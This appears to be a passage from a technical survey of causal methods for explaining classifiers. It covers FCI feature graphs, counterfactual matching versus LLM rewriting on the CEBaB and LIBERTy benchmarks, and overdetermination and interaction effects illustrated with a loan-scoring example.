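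A sensitivity analysis requires a judgment about how strong an unmeasured confounder is. Sani and colleagues instead look for patterns in the data that only a hidden common cause could produce. They want to explain image classifiers with features that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing. In their model, the true label influences these features, the features determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the prediction. Two features can therefore be correlated because both reflect the label, even if the classifier responds to only one. The list of features may also omit something important, such as the lighting.

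The method has five steps:

1. Collect images with labels for the features, and record the classifier's prediction for each image.
2. Draw a link between every pair of variables, treating the prediction as one of them.
3. Remove the link between two variables if they are statistically independent, either across all images or among images that agree on some of the other variables.
4. Work out which directions of influence fit the links that remain, given that a prediction cannot cause a feature of the image.
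5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on resampled data, and count how often each link appears.

Steps 2 to 4 are an existing algorithm called FCI (fast causal inference). The analyst reads the result from the links between the features and the prediction:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
| Feature ↔ prediction | The feature is not a cause, but the two share a hidden cause |
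| Feature ∘→ prediction | The feature is a cause, or there is hidden confounding, or both |
| No link | The two are independent once some of the other variables are fixed |

Sani and colleagues tested this on simulated pictures of circles, triangles, and horizontal and vertical bars. Bars were more common in pictures with a true label of 1, and triangles were more common in pictures with a circle or a horizontal bar. The classifier was a neural network that recognised the shapes, followed by a logistic regression that predicted the label with 77.89% accuracy. The regression's coefficients imply that it predicts 1 only if a picture has both a horizontal and a vertical bar. Its coefficients for circles (0.09) and triangles (0.07) are too small to change any prediction.

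They then left horizontal bars off the list of features. The algorithm still classified vertical bars as a possible cause, and it correctly linked triangles to the prediction with a double-headed arrow. It can do this because circles play the same part here as the scholarship lottery. Circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles influenced the prediction, circles would be associated with the prediction too. They are not, so triangles cannot be a cause. The prediction cannot cause triangles either, so the two must share a hidden cause, which is the missing horizontal bar.

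Without the job column, the loan log contains only two variables, the degree and the score, so it has no third variable like the circles. The degree and the score are associated, and the algorithm would return "degree ∘→ score", meaning that the degree affects the score, the two share a hidden confounder, or both. This is true but doesn't help the analyst. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that results can be this weak when the data do not rule out confounding, and they suggest adding background knowledge where it is available.

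### Birds and X-rays

Their first experiment with real images used photographs of birds with 312 labeled attributes, which they condensed into 26. They sorted the species into nine groups, such as sparrows and gulls, and trained a neural network on part of a balanced set of 3,538 photographs. The network identified the right group 86.57% of the time. Across 50 resampled datasets, wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape came out most often as causes or possible causes. Wing colour and tail pattern did not seem to matter. Two popular methods that highlight important pixels could not make such distinctions, because highlighting a wing does not show whether its shape, pattern or colour was important.

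The second experiment used 240 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The network's accuracy was 74.55%. Across 100 resampled datasets, the most stable causes or possible causes were infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Masses and nodules were not among them.

Sani and colleagues find these results reassuring because the features make sense to a birdwatcher or a doctor, but that is weak evidence about what a network does, especially one that is wrong about a quarter of the time. The choice of X-rays is also a problem because the comparison images all came from reports with no findings, so any image with one of the seven listed findings was a pneumonia image. A finding could therefore be associated with the prediction only because the network had recognised pneumonia by some other sign. The algorithm allows for this in principle,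 but the counts combine definite causes with possible ones, and confounding has not been ruled out for the possible ones. Editing the relevant part of some images and running the networks again would have been a more direct test.

The results may also depend on how strict the independence tests are. The September 2023 version of *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* used a significance threshold of 0.00001 for the birds, while the version published in 2025 used 0.05. The text of the earlier version lists size, eye colour and bill shape as the most stable features, not the wings and tail. But one of its figure captions already lists wing shape and wing pattern, so we cannot tell whether the threshold changed the results.

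The method also depends on faithfulness, which fails if opposite effects cancel out. Suppose a degree raises men's scores from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers women's from 0.5 to 0.4, and that men and women each make up half of the people with degrees and half of those without. Then half of the people with degrees score 0.4 and half score 0.5, and the same is true of those without. The algorithm would remove the link between degree and score, although a degree changes everyone's score.

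No feature on the list may be completely determined by another, so the list cannot include both RAP and DDP, the two measures of jitter in the Parkinson's data. Someone also has to label the features. The resulting graph has no effect sizes, so the analyst cannot tell from it whether an effect is 0.10 or 0.40. One practical advantage is that the method needs only the predictions, not access to the classifier.

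### Hidden confounders and the ranking of effects

An explanation can rank effects correctly even if it gets their sizes wrong. In the full loan table, the raw gap in scores is 0.56 for a job and 0.40 for a degree. The true effects are 0.50 and 0.10, so the order is right. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method *order-faithful* if, on average over datasets, it ranks changes in the same order as their true effects. Raw gaps do not always have this property. Suppose the bank also adds 0.20 for home owners, who are equally common among all kinds of applicants. The raw gap is then 0.20 for owning a home and 0.40 for a degree, although owning a home has twice the true effect of a degree.

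Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. They define a "non-causal" method as any calculation from a list of texts, the classifier's outputs for them, and the values of the concept under study. They prove that for any process that generates texts, there is a slightly modified process and a classifier for which such a method ranks two effects wrongly.

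A version of the second part for the loan example uses a different program:

score = 0.2 + 0.1·D + 0.05·J + 0.45·U

Here U is an unrecorded input that always equals J, such as whether the applicant's salary is paid into an account at the bank. All 100 scores are the same as under the original rule, but the direct effect of the job entry drops from 0.50 to 0.05, below the 0.10 for a degree. Any method that uses only the log must give the same ranking for both programs, so it is wrong about one of them.

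The proof uses the same idea. Let C₁ be a concept whose effect exceeds that of another concept by d. Gat and colleagues add a hidden variable C₀ that equals 1 exactly when C₁ has its new value c₁′, and define a new classifier

f′(x) = f(x) − 2d·[C₁ = c₁′] + 2d·[C₀ = 1]

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. In the records, the two extra terms always cancel. When someone changes C₁ and leaves C₀ alone, they do not, and the effect of C₁ falls by 2d, which puts it below the other. (The printed proof attaches the extra terms to the old value of C₁, which would raise its effect by 2d. Attaching them to the new value, as here, corrects the sign.)

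The new classifier needs access to C₀, which is not in the text. Gat and colleagues give it "oracle access" for simplicity, and suggest that in practice the hidden variable might alter the text before it reaches the classifier. In either case, the classifier's output depends on something missing from the log, so the proof does not cover a classifier that receives exactly the recorded text and nothing else.

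The first part of the theorem follows almost directly from a definition. Gat and colleagues call a text x̃ an approximate counterfactual if

f(x̃) = f(true counterfactual) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

When there are hidden confounders, the errors may not average zero. If they do, the average estimated effect equals the true average effect, and the ranking is right. In the loan log without the job column, the matches for graduates score 0.30 on average, while the graduates would score 0.60 without their degrees. The average error is −0.30, so the matches don't meet the definition of approximate counterfactuals, which requires errors that average zero.

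The theorem thus allows a hidden confounder to make the non-causal methods fail, but assumes that the approximate counterfactuals remain valid. Matching can even belong to both categories. Once the embedding is fixed, a matching estimate is calculated from recorded texts, outputs and concept values, so the second part of the theorem also applies to it. This is not a contradiction, because the errors of the matches no longer average zero in the modified process.

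To find good counterfactuals, Gat and colleagues assume that the analyst has a causal graph of the concepts and that the effect is *identifiable*, meaning that it can be determined from the graph and the recorded variables. In their graph for restaurant reviews, unrecorded circumstances may influence food, service, ambiance and noise, but holding the other three concepts fixed is enough to estimate the effect of service. The graph also treats a review's style and length as independent of the four concepts. If critical customers write more harshly and complain more about service, that assumption is false, and style is a hidden confounder.

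Hidden confounders are a bigger problem for matching than for rewriting. A match for a review with bad service may come from a more easygoing customer, so the estimated effect of service would include the effect of a milder style. A rewrite starts from the same customer's text and can keep its style. Rewriting can also bias the estimate, as with the language model that corrected typos whenever it rewrote a film review, but this bias comes from the editing, not from differences between customers.

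## Testing the estimates against known effects

We can check any estimate for the loan classifier by putting numbers into the classifier's formula. Estimates for text are harder to check, because a review has no column for service. To get a known effect, researchers need a second version of the review, written as it would have been if the service had been different. They run the classifier on both versions and use the difference in output as the reference. A method under test receives only the original review and a description of the change, and its estimate should come as close to the reference as possible.

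### Two scores

Text classifiers usually return a probability for each class, so an effect is a list of changes. Suppose a classifier sorts restaurant reviews into low, middle and high ratings. For a review with a rude waiter it returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and for the same review with a friendly waiter it returns 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The *individual concept effect* of better service on this review is the difference:

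e = (−0.5, 0, 0.5)

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, compared effects like this with estimates in three ways. If ê is the estimate and ‖e‖ is the length of e (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the measures are

L2 distance = ‖e − ê‖

cosine distance = 1 − (e·ê) / (‖e‖ ‖ê‖)

norm difference = | ‖e‖ − ‖ê‖ |

Cosine distance depends only on the direction of the effect, the norm difference only on its size, and L2 distance on both. The *error distance* is the mean of the three. Here it is for two estimates of the effect above:

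| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Error distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, 0, 0.3) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| (−0.4, 0.4, 0) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The top-row estimate has the right direction but is too small. The bottom-row estimate is closer to the right size, but it moves the probability to the middle rating instead of the high one.

A perfect estimate scores 0, but there is no fixed score for a useless one. If a classifier barely responds to any feature, the L2 distance and norm difference will be small for almost any estimate near zero, while the cosine distance may be large because tiny effects can point in any direction. Comparing several methods on one classifier is therefore safer than comparing one method across several classifiers.

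Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, added a score for order-faithfulness. It takes two possible changes to the same text and checks, class by class, whether the method ranks their effects correctly. Suppose that making the restaurant quieter has a true effect of (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and that a method estimates (−0.3, 0, 0.3) for service and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2) for noise. Subtracting the effect of noise from the effect of service gives

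true difference: (−0.3, −0.1, 0.4)

estimated difference: (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1)

The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. Guessing would score about 0.5. Gat and colleagues defined their property for average effects, whereas this score counts correct rankings on individual texts.

### Reviews edited by people

To build their benchmark, Abraham and colleagues had crowdworkers edit 2,299 reviews from the website OpenTable. Each edit made the review positive or negative about one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise), or removed any mention of that concept, and was supposed to leave everything else alone. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers labeled each text for the four concepts and gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited concept had the intended value.

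The star ratings reveal how much the edits mattered to human readers. We can compare that with how much they mattered to a classifier, in this case the language model BERT after training on OpenTable reviews. The figures are the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive:

| Concept | Human ratings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
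| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Service has a much larger effect on BERT's predictions (1.42) than on the ratings people give (0.98), so a correct explanation of BERT must give the effect as 1.42.

Abraham and colleagues tested six published explanation methods against a simple baseline that matches on predicted concept values. The baseline did best overall. Only INLP, which deletes the parts of a network's internal representation that reveal a concept, tied with it on cosine distance.

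The comparison somewhat favored concept matching, which used the predicted labels and the direction of the change. Three of its competitors, TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM, used neither. INLP and CausaLM can also estimate only the effect of removing a concept from the text, not the effect of changing it, such as from bad service to good. However, these methods need access to the network's internals or its training, while concept matching needs only its outputs.

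### Training a proxy

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used the same benchmark to test an explainer that learns from pairs of texts. They train a copy of the classifier to match the original's output on plain reviews. They also train it to predict the original's output on an edited review, given only the unedited review and a marker that describes the edit, such as "service becomes positive". After training, the copy can estimate an effect without an edited text. In a variant, they replace the marker with part of the network's internal state, taken from another review with good service.

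On BERT, the best earlier results had an average error of 0.59. The proxy with markers reduced this to 0.49 when it was trained on 74,574 pairs of real reviews that differed in the label of one concept, the same kind of pairs that concept matching uses. With that many pairs, the proxy can average out much of the accidental difference within each pair. When Wu and colleagues trained it on 19,684 pairs that included human edits, the error fell to 0.35.

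Someone without access to the classifier's weights could not use the method in this form, because the proxy starts from those weights. The result for human edits also depends on having thousands of them, written under the same instructions as the test edits. Wu and colleagues found that counterfactual texts written by GPT-3 did almost as well as the proxies when the prompt included examples of human edits.

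### Matching against rewriting in 2023

Gat and colleagues then compared matching with rewriting on five rating classifiers. Three were small language models trained on the reviews (DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa), and two were versions of Llama 2 that rated reviews without such training. Four concepts with three values each give 24 possible changes. These are the average errors over all the changes and classifiers:

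| Method | One match or rewrite | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Random matching | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Embedding trained to predict the rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| General embeddings (two kinds) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Concept matching | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Embedding trained to find counterfactuals | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
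| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Rewriting had roughly half the error of matching. The best rewriter was T5, a small language model trained on the crowdworkers' edits. Propensity matching did worse than picking a review at random. This is unsurprising because most reviews state the concept and have propensities close to 0 or 1.

Using ten matches or rewrites helped every method, and the three weakest matchers gained the most. The trained embedding's advantage over random matching shrank from 0.14 to 0.08. Averaging over mediocre matches therefore provides much of the benefit of a single good match.

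When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, the error of their embedding fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The embedding could evidently identify the right text when it was available, but the ordinary candidate set, half of a collection of 1,463 reviews, rarely contained anything close to it. A larger collection should help, although no real collection will contain a second review by the same diner of the same dinner in which only the service is better.

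The elaborate training of the embedding made little difference with these ordinary candidates. The error stayed at 0.52 when all the ChatGPT-written texts were left out of training. The training mattered when Gat and colleagues added candidate texts in which the wrong concept had changed. The full embedding then had an error of 0.58, compared with 0.70 for a version trained without such texts.

They repeated the comparison on tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change, using classifiers that predict the writer's stance. The concepts were the writer's age, gender and job, and the candidates for each tweet came from different subjects. Averaged over one and ten matches, the error was 0.39 for rewriting by ChatGPT, 0.59 for the trained embedding and 0.66 for random matching. When the candidates included the reference texts, the embedding's error was 0.10. The tweets are a weaker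 test of rewriting than the restaurant reviews, because GPT-4 wrote the reference texts and ChatGPT may write in a similar way.

### Texts generated from a causal model

In January 2026, Toker and colleagues published a benchmark in which the ranking was the other way round. They wanted reference texts that follow from an explicit causal model instead of an editor's judgment. In one of their three datasets, a classifier reads an interview with a nurse and predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. They produced each pair of interviews in four steps:

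1. Draw values for the nurse's gender, age and race, then calculate the department, seniority and other concepts from these and some random noise.
2. Choose a template, which sets the questions, and a persona, which supplies a few facts about the nurse's life.
3. Have GPT-4o write the interview from all of this, with the randomness in its choice of words turned off.
4. Change one concept, recalculate everything it influences with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write the interview again from the same template and persona.

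The other datasets consist of patients' descriptions of their symptoms, which a classifier uses to predict a disease, and job applicants' personal statements, which it uses to predict their quality.

Step 4 makes the reference a total effect. The formula for the nurse's department is

department = 0.5·gender + 0.4·race + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3, where 1 is intensive care and 2 is psychiatry. (The formula is invented, and the benchmark does not depend on its being true of real nurses.) One example is a male African American nurse, for whom gender is 1 and race is 0. He works in psychiatry, so 0.9 + noise must round to 2, and the noise must be between 0.6 and 1.6. If he were a woman, the sum would be 0.5 lower. She would work in intensive care if the noise was below 1.1 and in psychiatry if it was above. In this case it was below, so the second interview is with a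 woman in intensive care. Someone who edited the first interview could not have known that, because the noise appears nowhere in the text.

Toker and colleagues had 13 people check a sample of the texts. These reviewers found the intended concept values in 94% of cases overall, but only 85% for the job applicants, so some of the changes may not appear in the texts.

The tests compared eight methods on five models. DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5 had been trained for each task, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o had not. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the counterfactual texts for the rewriting method. The embedding and concept-probability methods averaged over three matches.

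| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, embedding trained on the classifier's task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence embedding | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, untrained DeBERTa embedding | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (erases a concept inside the network) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

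LEACE is difficult to compare with the other methods because it could be applied only to the disease data and the three trained models. The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, ranks concepts only by their importance over a whole dataset. It ordered 41% of concept pairs correctly, compared with 62% for rewriting and 84% for the best matcher.

### Why rewriting lost

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how people produced the earlier reference texts. Crowdworkers and language models both change a text as little as possible, so a language model can score well on restaurant reviews by imitating a human editor. In the new datasets, changing one concept can change others, and the language model has to predict how.

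The benchmarks do differ in this way, but the human edits are still a reasonable reference. They measure something closer to a direct effect, which is what matters to a developer who wants to know how a classifier responds to a complaint about the waiter. The simulated texts are suited to estimating how the prediction would differ if the nurse had been a woman, including through any other changes this would make to the text.

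The explanation also does not fit the results very well. Matching on concept values holds the other concepts fixed, including those that should change, yet it beat rewriting, which allowed them to change. In the disease dataset, five of the seven symptoms influence no other symptom, so removing dizziness, for example, leaves the others unchanged, much like a human edit of a review. If the main problem were changes spreading to other concepts, rewriting should have done relatively well on this dataset, but it had its worst results there, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36.

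For Llama on the disease data, the order-faithfulness of rewriting was only 0.10. Random errors would give about 0.5, so the estimates must have been systematically reversed or often exactly tied. When two changes have tied estimates, their difference has no sign, so it cannot agree with the true one. Either explanation would suggest a problem with the rewriting on this dataset. Without the disease data, rewriting has an average error of 0.50, about the same as the two general-purpose embeddings at 0.51. The best matcher's error is still much lower, at 0.34.

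The choice of rewriting prompt matters less. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts and used the one they called the best, which lists the concepts that may change and those that may not. Another prompt had a slightly lower error in their results, 0.54 against 0.57. But the best matcher had an average error of 0.28 on the same data and models, so even with the better prompt, rewriting would have had almost twice the error of matching.

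### Who wrote the texts

Another difference, the source of the texts, may matter more. GPT-4o wrote the originals, the candidates for matching and the reference texts from the same kind of instructions, whereas Gemini wrote the rewrites. If human edits favoured methods that imitate human editors, these references may favour methods that use GPT-4o's texts.

GPT-4o also changed more than the concepts. In one pair of personal statements, the only listed change is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the second statement also adds mentions of leading teams and increasing client engagement. In a pair of patient descriptions, removing mild weakness led to a new sentence about the writer, a psychiatric technician, helping patients develop coping mechanisms. GPT-4o's way of writing is part of the causal model, so these differences are part of the effect by definition, and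 an editor who changed only the applicant's status would misestimate the effect.

The results for Llama suggest that this rewording can matter as much as the concepts. On the nurse interviews, Toker and colleagues summed the absolute changes in Llama's probabilities for each reference pair. The average was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, from gender to type of licence, whereas for Qwen it ranged from 0.60 to 1.31. A model that responds about equally to all seven concepts may be responding mostly to the new wording. A baseline like the paraphrases that Yang and colleagues used on medical questions would help test this. GPT-4o could write each interview twice with the same concept values, listed in a different order, to measure how much the prediction changes.

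Rewording also complicates the benchmark's findings about the models. Toker and colleagues conclude that models without task-specific training, including GPT-4o, are less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. This holds for the job applicants, but on the nurse interviews GPT-4o was more sensitive to race than the other four models, with an average change of 0.72.

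### A matcher that resembles the classifier

The best matcher uses the embedding of a DeBERTa network trained to predict the outcome, such as whether a nurse will experience violence. One of the five explained classifiers is also a DeBERTa network trained to predict that outcome. Averaging over the three datasets shows how much this resemblance helps:

| Explained model | Task-trained embedding | General sentence embedding | Rewriting |
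|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The task-trained embedding beats the general one by 0.33 when used to explain a network of its own type. Its lead is about half as large for T5 and Qwen, which share its task but not its architecture, and almost disappears for Llama and GPT-4o, which share neither. The average of 0.34 is therefore too optimistic for an outsider who studies a large commercial model. For GPT-4o's judgments of job applicants, rewriting had a lower error than the best matcher, 0.43 against 0.50, although the matcher ranked the effects slightly better.

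For this type of matcher, the comparison by Toker and colleagues disagrees with the earlier one on restaurant reviews, although they write that the two agree. Gat and colleagues found that an embedding trained to predict the star rating did no better than random matching. This is unsurprising, because such an embedding tends to select matches with the same rating as the original, which pushes the estimated effect towards zero. The figures for DistilBERT fit this explanation. The embedding's L2 distance was 0.72, better than the 0.88 for random matching, but its cosine distance was 0.78, worse than 0.64. Estimates that are too small and point in arbitrary directions would produce this pattern.

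It is not clear why the same idea worked so well on the simulated texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task makes the neighbours more meaningful. Perhaps the network learned to represent a nurse's department, age and gender separately, because each affects the outcome, and to ignore the hobbies and anecdotes. The nearest nurse of the other gender would then be similar in the other features the classifier uses. That would also explain why the method works best for classifiers that resemble the matcher, since they are likely to use the same features.

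The eight methods did not include random matching or the embedding that Gat and colleagues trained to find counterfactuals. Without random matching, we cannot tell how an error of 0.49 or 0.51 compares with the error from randomly matched texts.

### Later work

Newer models have superseded all the models in these experiments, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the losing texts. A current model might better predict how a change spreads, or match the original's style more closely, but it still could not recover the noise that determined whether the nurse moved to intensive care.

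More recent papers use the two benchmarks mainly for other purposes. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) turns the restaurant labels into a reasoning task with no effects to estimate. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) applies newer models, including Gemini 2 Flash and Qwen3-14B, to the disease descriptions. It graphs how each model appears to get from symptoms to a diagnosis, and judges the graph by its stability and how well it predicts the model's behaviour, rather than by its error against known effects.

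Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' way of producing texts could still improve rewriting. After each rewrite, the model labels the concepts in the new text. They keep the text only if the intended concept has changed and at most one or two others have. Otherwise they tell the model what went wrong and let it try again, up to five times. Toker and colleagues describe no such check on Gemini's rewrites, so some of the error they measured may come from failed edits. The check is limited, though, because the same model writes and labels the text.

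*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for the view that resembling a human edit is not enough. In the study, language models edited texts to change their own decisions, and larger models succeeded more often. Guiding the model with a rationale in the prompt made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that people had picked out, but less likely to change the decision. The study tested whether edits changed the decision, not whether they gave the right effect size, so it cannot settle which benchmark is the better guide.

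## What a correct effect estimate leaves unexplained

Even an estimate with no error can leave out most of what a classifier does. Suppose the bank's program now only approves or refuses applications, and an analyst measures the direct effect of a degree perfectly by changing D and running the program again. One possible rule approves applicants who have at least one of a degree and a stable job. Another, which would be odd for a bank, approves applicants who have exactly one. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the 100 applicants fare as follows:

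| Applicants | Degree | Stable job | "At least one" | Effect of degree | "Exactly one" | Effect of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the "at least one" rule, removing either the degree or the job alone changes nothing for the 40 applicants with both, because the other is enough for approval. Each feature therefore has an individual effect of zero for these applicants, but removing both turns an approval into a refusal. Under the "exactly one" rule, a degree changes the decision for all 100 applicants. It gets the 50 without a job approved and the 50 with a job refused, so its average effect is zero.

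Philosophers call the first problem *overdetermination*. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so taking away one throw makes no difference. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who switch off the components of a neural network one at a time will miss redundant causes for the same reason. He recommends also switching on components that were off. For the loan classifier, this means adding a degree to the applications of the 40 people who have neither, all of whom the bank would then approve. This method would not help if the bank required both, because adding only a degree would not change its decision on these applicants.

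Mueller also points out that the effects of similar components in a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. The bank's original score works like this. With a threshold of 0.25, it produces exactly the "at least one" decisions, and removing the degree of an applicant who has both lowers her score from 0.8 to 0.7. An analyst would need to see the scores to notice this effect, because the decision doesn't change.

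### Estimates that recover what was missed

Changing both features at once reveals the redundancy in the "at least one" rule. It reveals nothing about the "exactly one" rule, which refuses applicants with both and applicants with neither. There the analyst needs the effects within subgroups, which are −1 for applicants with a job and 1 for the others. The difference between the two subgroup effects measures the *interaction* of the features:

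[f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)] − [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)]

where f(D, J) is the output. This is −1 for "at least one", −2 for "exactly one" and 0 for the bank's original score, in which a degree adds 0.10 for everybody.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, measure two other properties of a condition c, such as having a degree:

sufficiency = P(output = y | c holds)

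necessity = P(c holds | output = y)

Under the "at least one" rule, the bank approves every degree holder, so a degree has a sufficiency of 1. Its necessity is 50/60 = 0.83, because 10 of the 60 approved applicants have only a job. Under the "exactly one" rule, the sufficiency of a degree is 10/50 = 0.20. "A degree and no job" has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.50, because the other half of the approvals go to people with a job and no degree. These two groups together describe the rule completely, although the average effect of a degree was zero.

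Both measures depend on which cases the analyst uses to calculate them. If a program approves everyone with a job and ignores degrees, a degree has a sufficiency of 0.80 in the log, because 80% of degree holders have jobs. If the analyst assigns degrees at random and runs the program again, the figure drops to 0.50, the overall approval rate. Watson and colleagues allow the analyst to use either set of cases.

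With two features there is only one pair to test, but the number of combinations grows quickly:

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Sets of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |

According to *SPEX* (2025), which describes a method for explaining language models, the work of listing all interactions among up to d of n features grows as nᵈ. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces this work by relying on patterns observed in language models: few interactions matter, those that do involve few features, and large sets of interacting features usually contain smaller sets that also matter. The "exactly one" rule does not fit the last pattern. Its two features interact strongly, but neither has an average effect on its own, so a search that starts from single features could miss the interaction.

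### The average can change when the program has not

Under the "at least one" rule, a degree changes the decision only for applicants without a job, so its average effect equals their share of the population. If more applicants have jobs, the effect falls, and under the "exactly one" rule it can even change sign.

| Share of applicants with a job | "At least one" | "Exactly one" | Original score |
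|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.10 |

An auditor who finds that the effect of a degree on approval has fallen from 0.50 to 0.10 therefore can't conclude that the bank has changed its program. An unchanged average effect doesn't show that the program is the same, either. Suppose the bank switches from approving anyone with a degree or a job to approving only applicants with both. A degree then changes the decision only for the 50 applicants who have a job, and its average effect is still 0.50, although the bank now refuses 20 people it used to approve.

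The subgroup effects show what happened in both cases. In the first, the effect stays at 0 for people with a job and 1 for people without one. In the second, the two values swap. If the auditor needs a single number to compare years, she can apply each year's subgroup effects to one fixed population.

### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Two programs that always give the same outputs have the same effects for every applicant and every set of features, but they may work differently. One program for the "at least one" rule could check the degree first and approve graduates without reading the job entry. Another could check the job first and approve applicants who have one without reading the degree entry. Comparing outputs cannot reveal this difference, but it would matter if the employment database went offline. The first program would still approve every graduate, while the second would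 get stuck on every application.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example with two small networks of noisy units. In one, the signal passes through all the units on its way to the output, and in the other it follows a single path. At a chosen delay, the two have identical output probabilities for every input. Their *integrated information*, which one theory identifies with consciousness, is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the second. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish the networks, however many are run. Recording one internal unit as well distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

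He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, which extends the "exactly one" rule to longer inputs. All 30 were 100% accurate, but they varied in how many internal units carried the answer.

Such differences can affect how sensitive a network is to noise. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows this in simple linear networks that have the same outputs but different internal representations. For example, suppose one network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies it by 6 and then by 1. Both return six times the input, but an error of 0.1 in the intermediate value changes the first network's output by 0.3 and the second's by 0.1.

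Looking inside a network doesn't always produce a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a network that computes the "exactly one" rule and found many parts that each computed the rule perfectly. Each part also had several valid interpretations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural methods, which study inputs and outputs, from mechanistic ones, which study a model's internal computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a strict division is misleading at best, because studying behaviour helps researchers find and describe what a mechanism has to explain. Effects can also rule out mechanisms. No program that adds points for a degree and a job and compares the total with one threshold could follow the "exactly one" rule. If either feature alone brought an applicant up to the threshold, both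 together would put her above it. So if a degree has an effect of 1 for applicants without a job and −1 for those with one, the program must combine the two features in some other way.

### What makes a difference, and to what

On the *interventionist* account of the philosopher James Woodward, a good explanation identifies something that would have made a difference. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, sets out three conditions that Woodward requires of a causal explanation:

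1. Its general claims and the facts it cites are at least approximately true.
2. According to the explanation, setting the features to their actual values produces the actual output.
3. It correctly describes at least one other setting that would produce a different output.

Under the "at least one" rule, the bank approves an applicant who has both a degree and a job. "Because she has a degree" fails the third condition, since the bank would have approved her without one. An explanation that cites both features passes, because the bank would have refused her if she had neither. The account can therefore handle redundancy as long as the explanation covers the right set of features. Applying it requires no knowledge of the program's internal steps, so the same explanation passes whether the program reads the degree or the job first.

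Watson accepts this account but argues that popular explanation methods don't make clear what they are explaining. In his example, an algorithm diagnoses Jack with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. Lowering the heart rate in Jack's record removes the diagnosis. This is a complete answer about the model, and it is easy to find with query access. But Jack may want to know what is happening in his body. A patient with his other measurements and a lower heart rate may be biologically impossible, and his heart rate may be only a proxy for the true cause.

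An analyst can answer this objection by stating the effect precisely. "The change in the diagnosis when only the heart rate in the file changes" can refer only to the model. Watson's own solution is similar. He holds that the correct kind of answer depends on the question's context, purpose and level, and he settles the dispute over Shapley values the same way.

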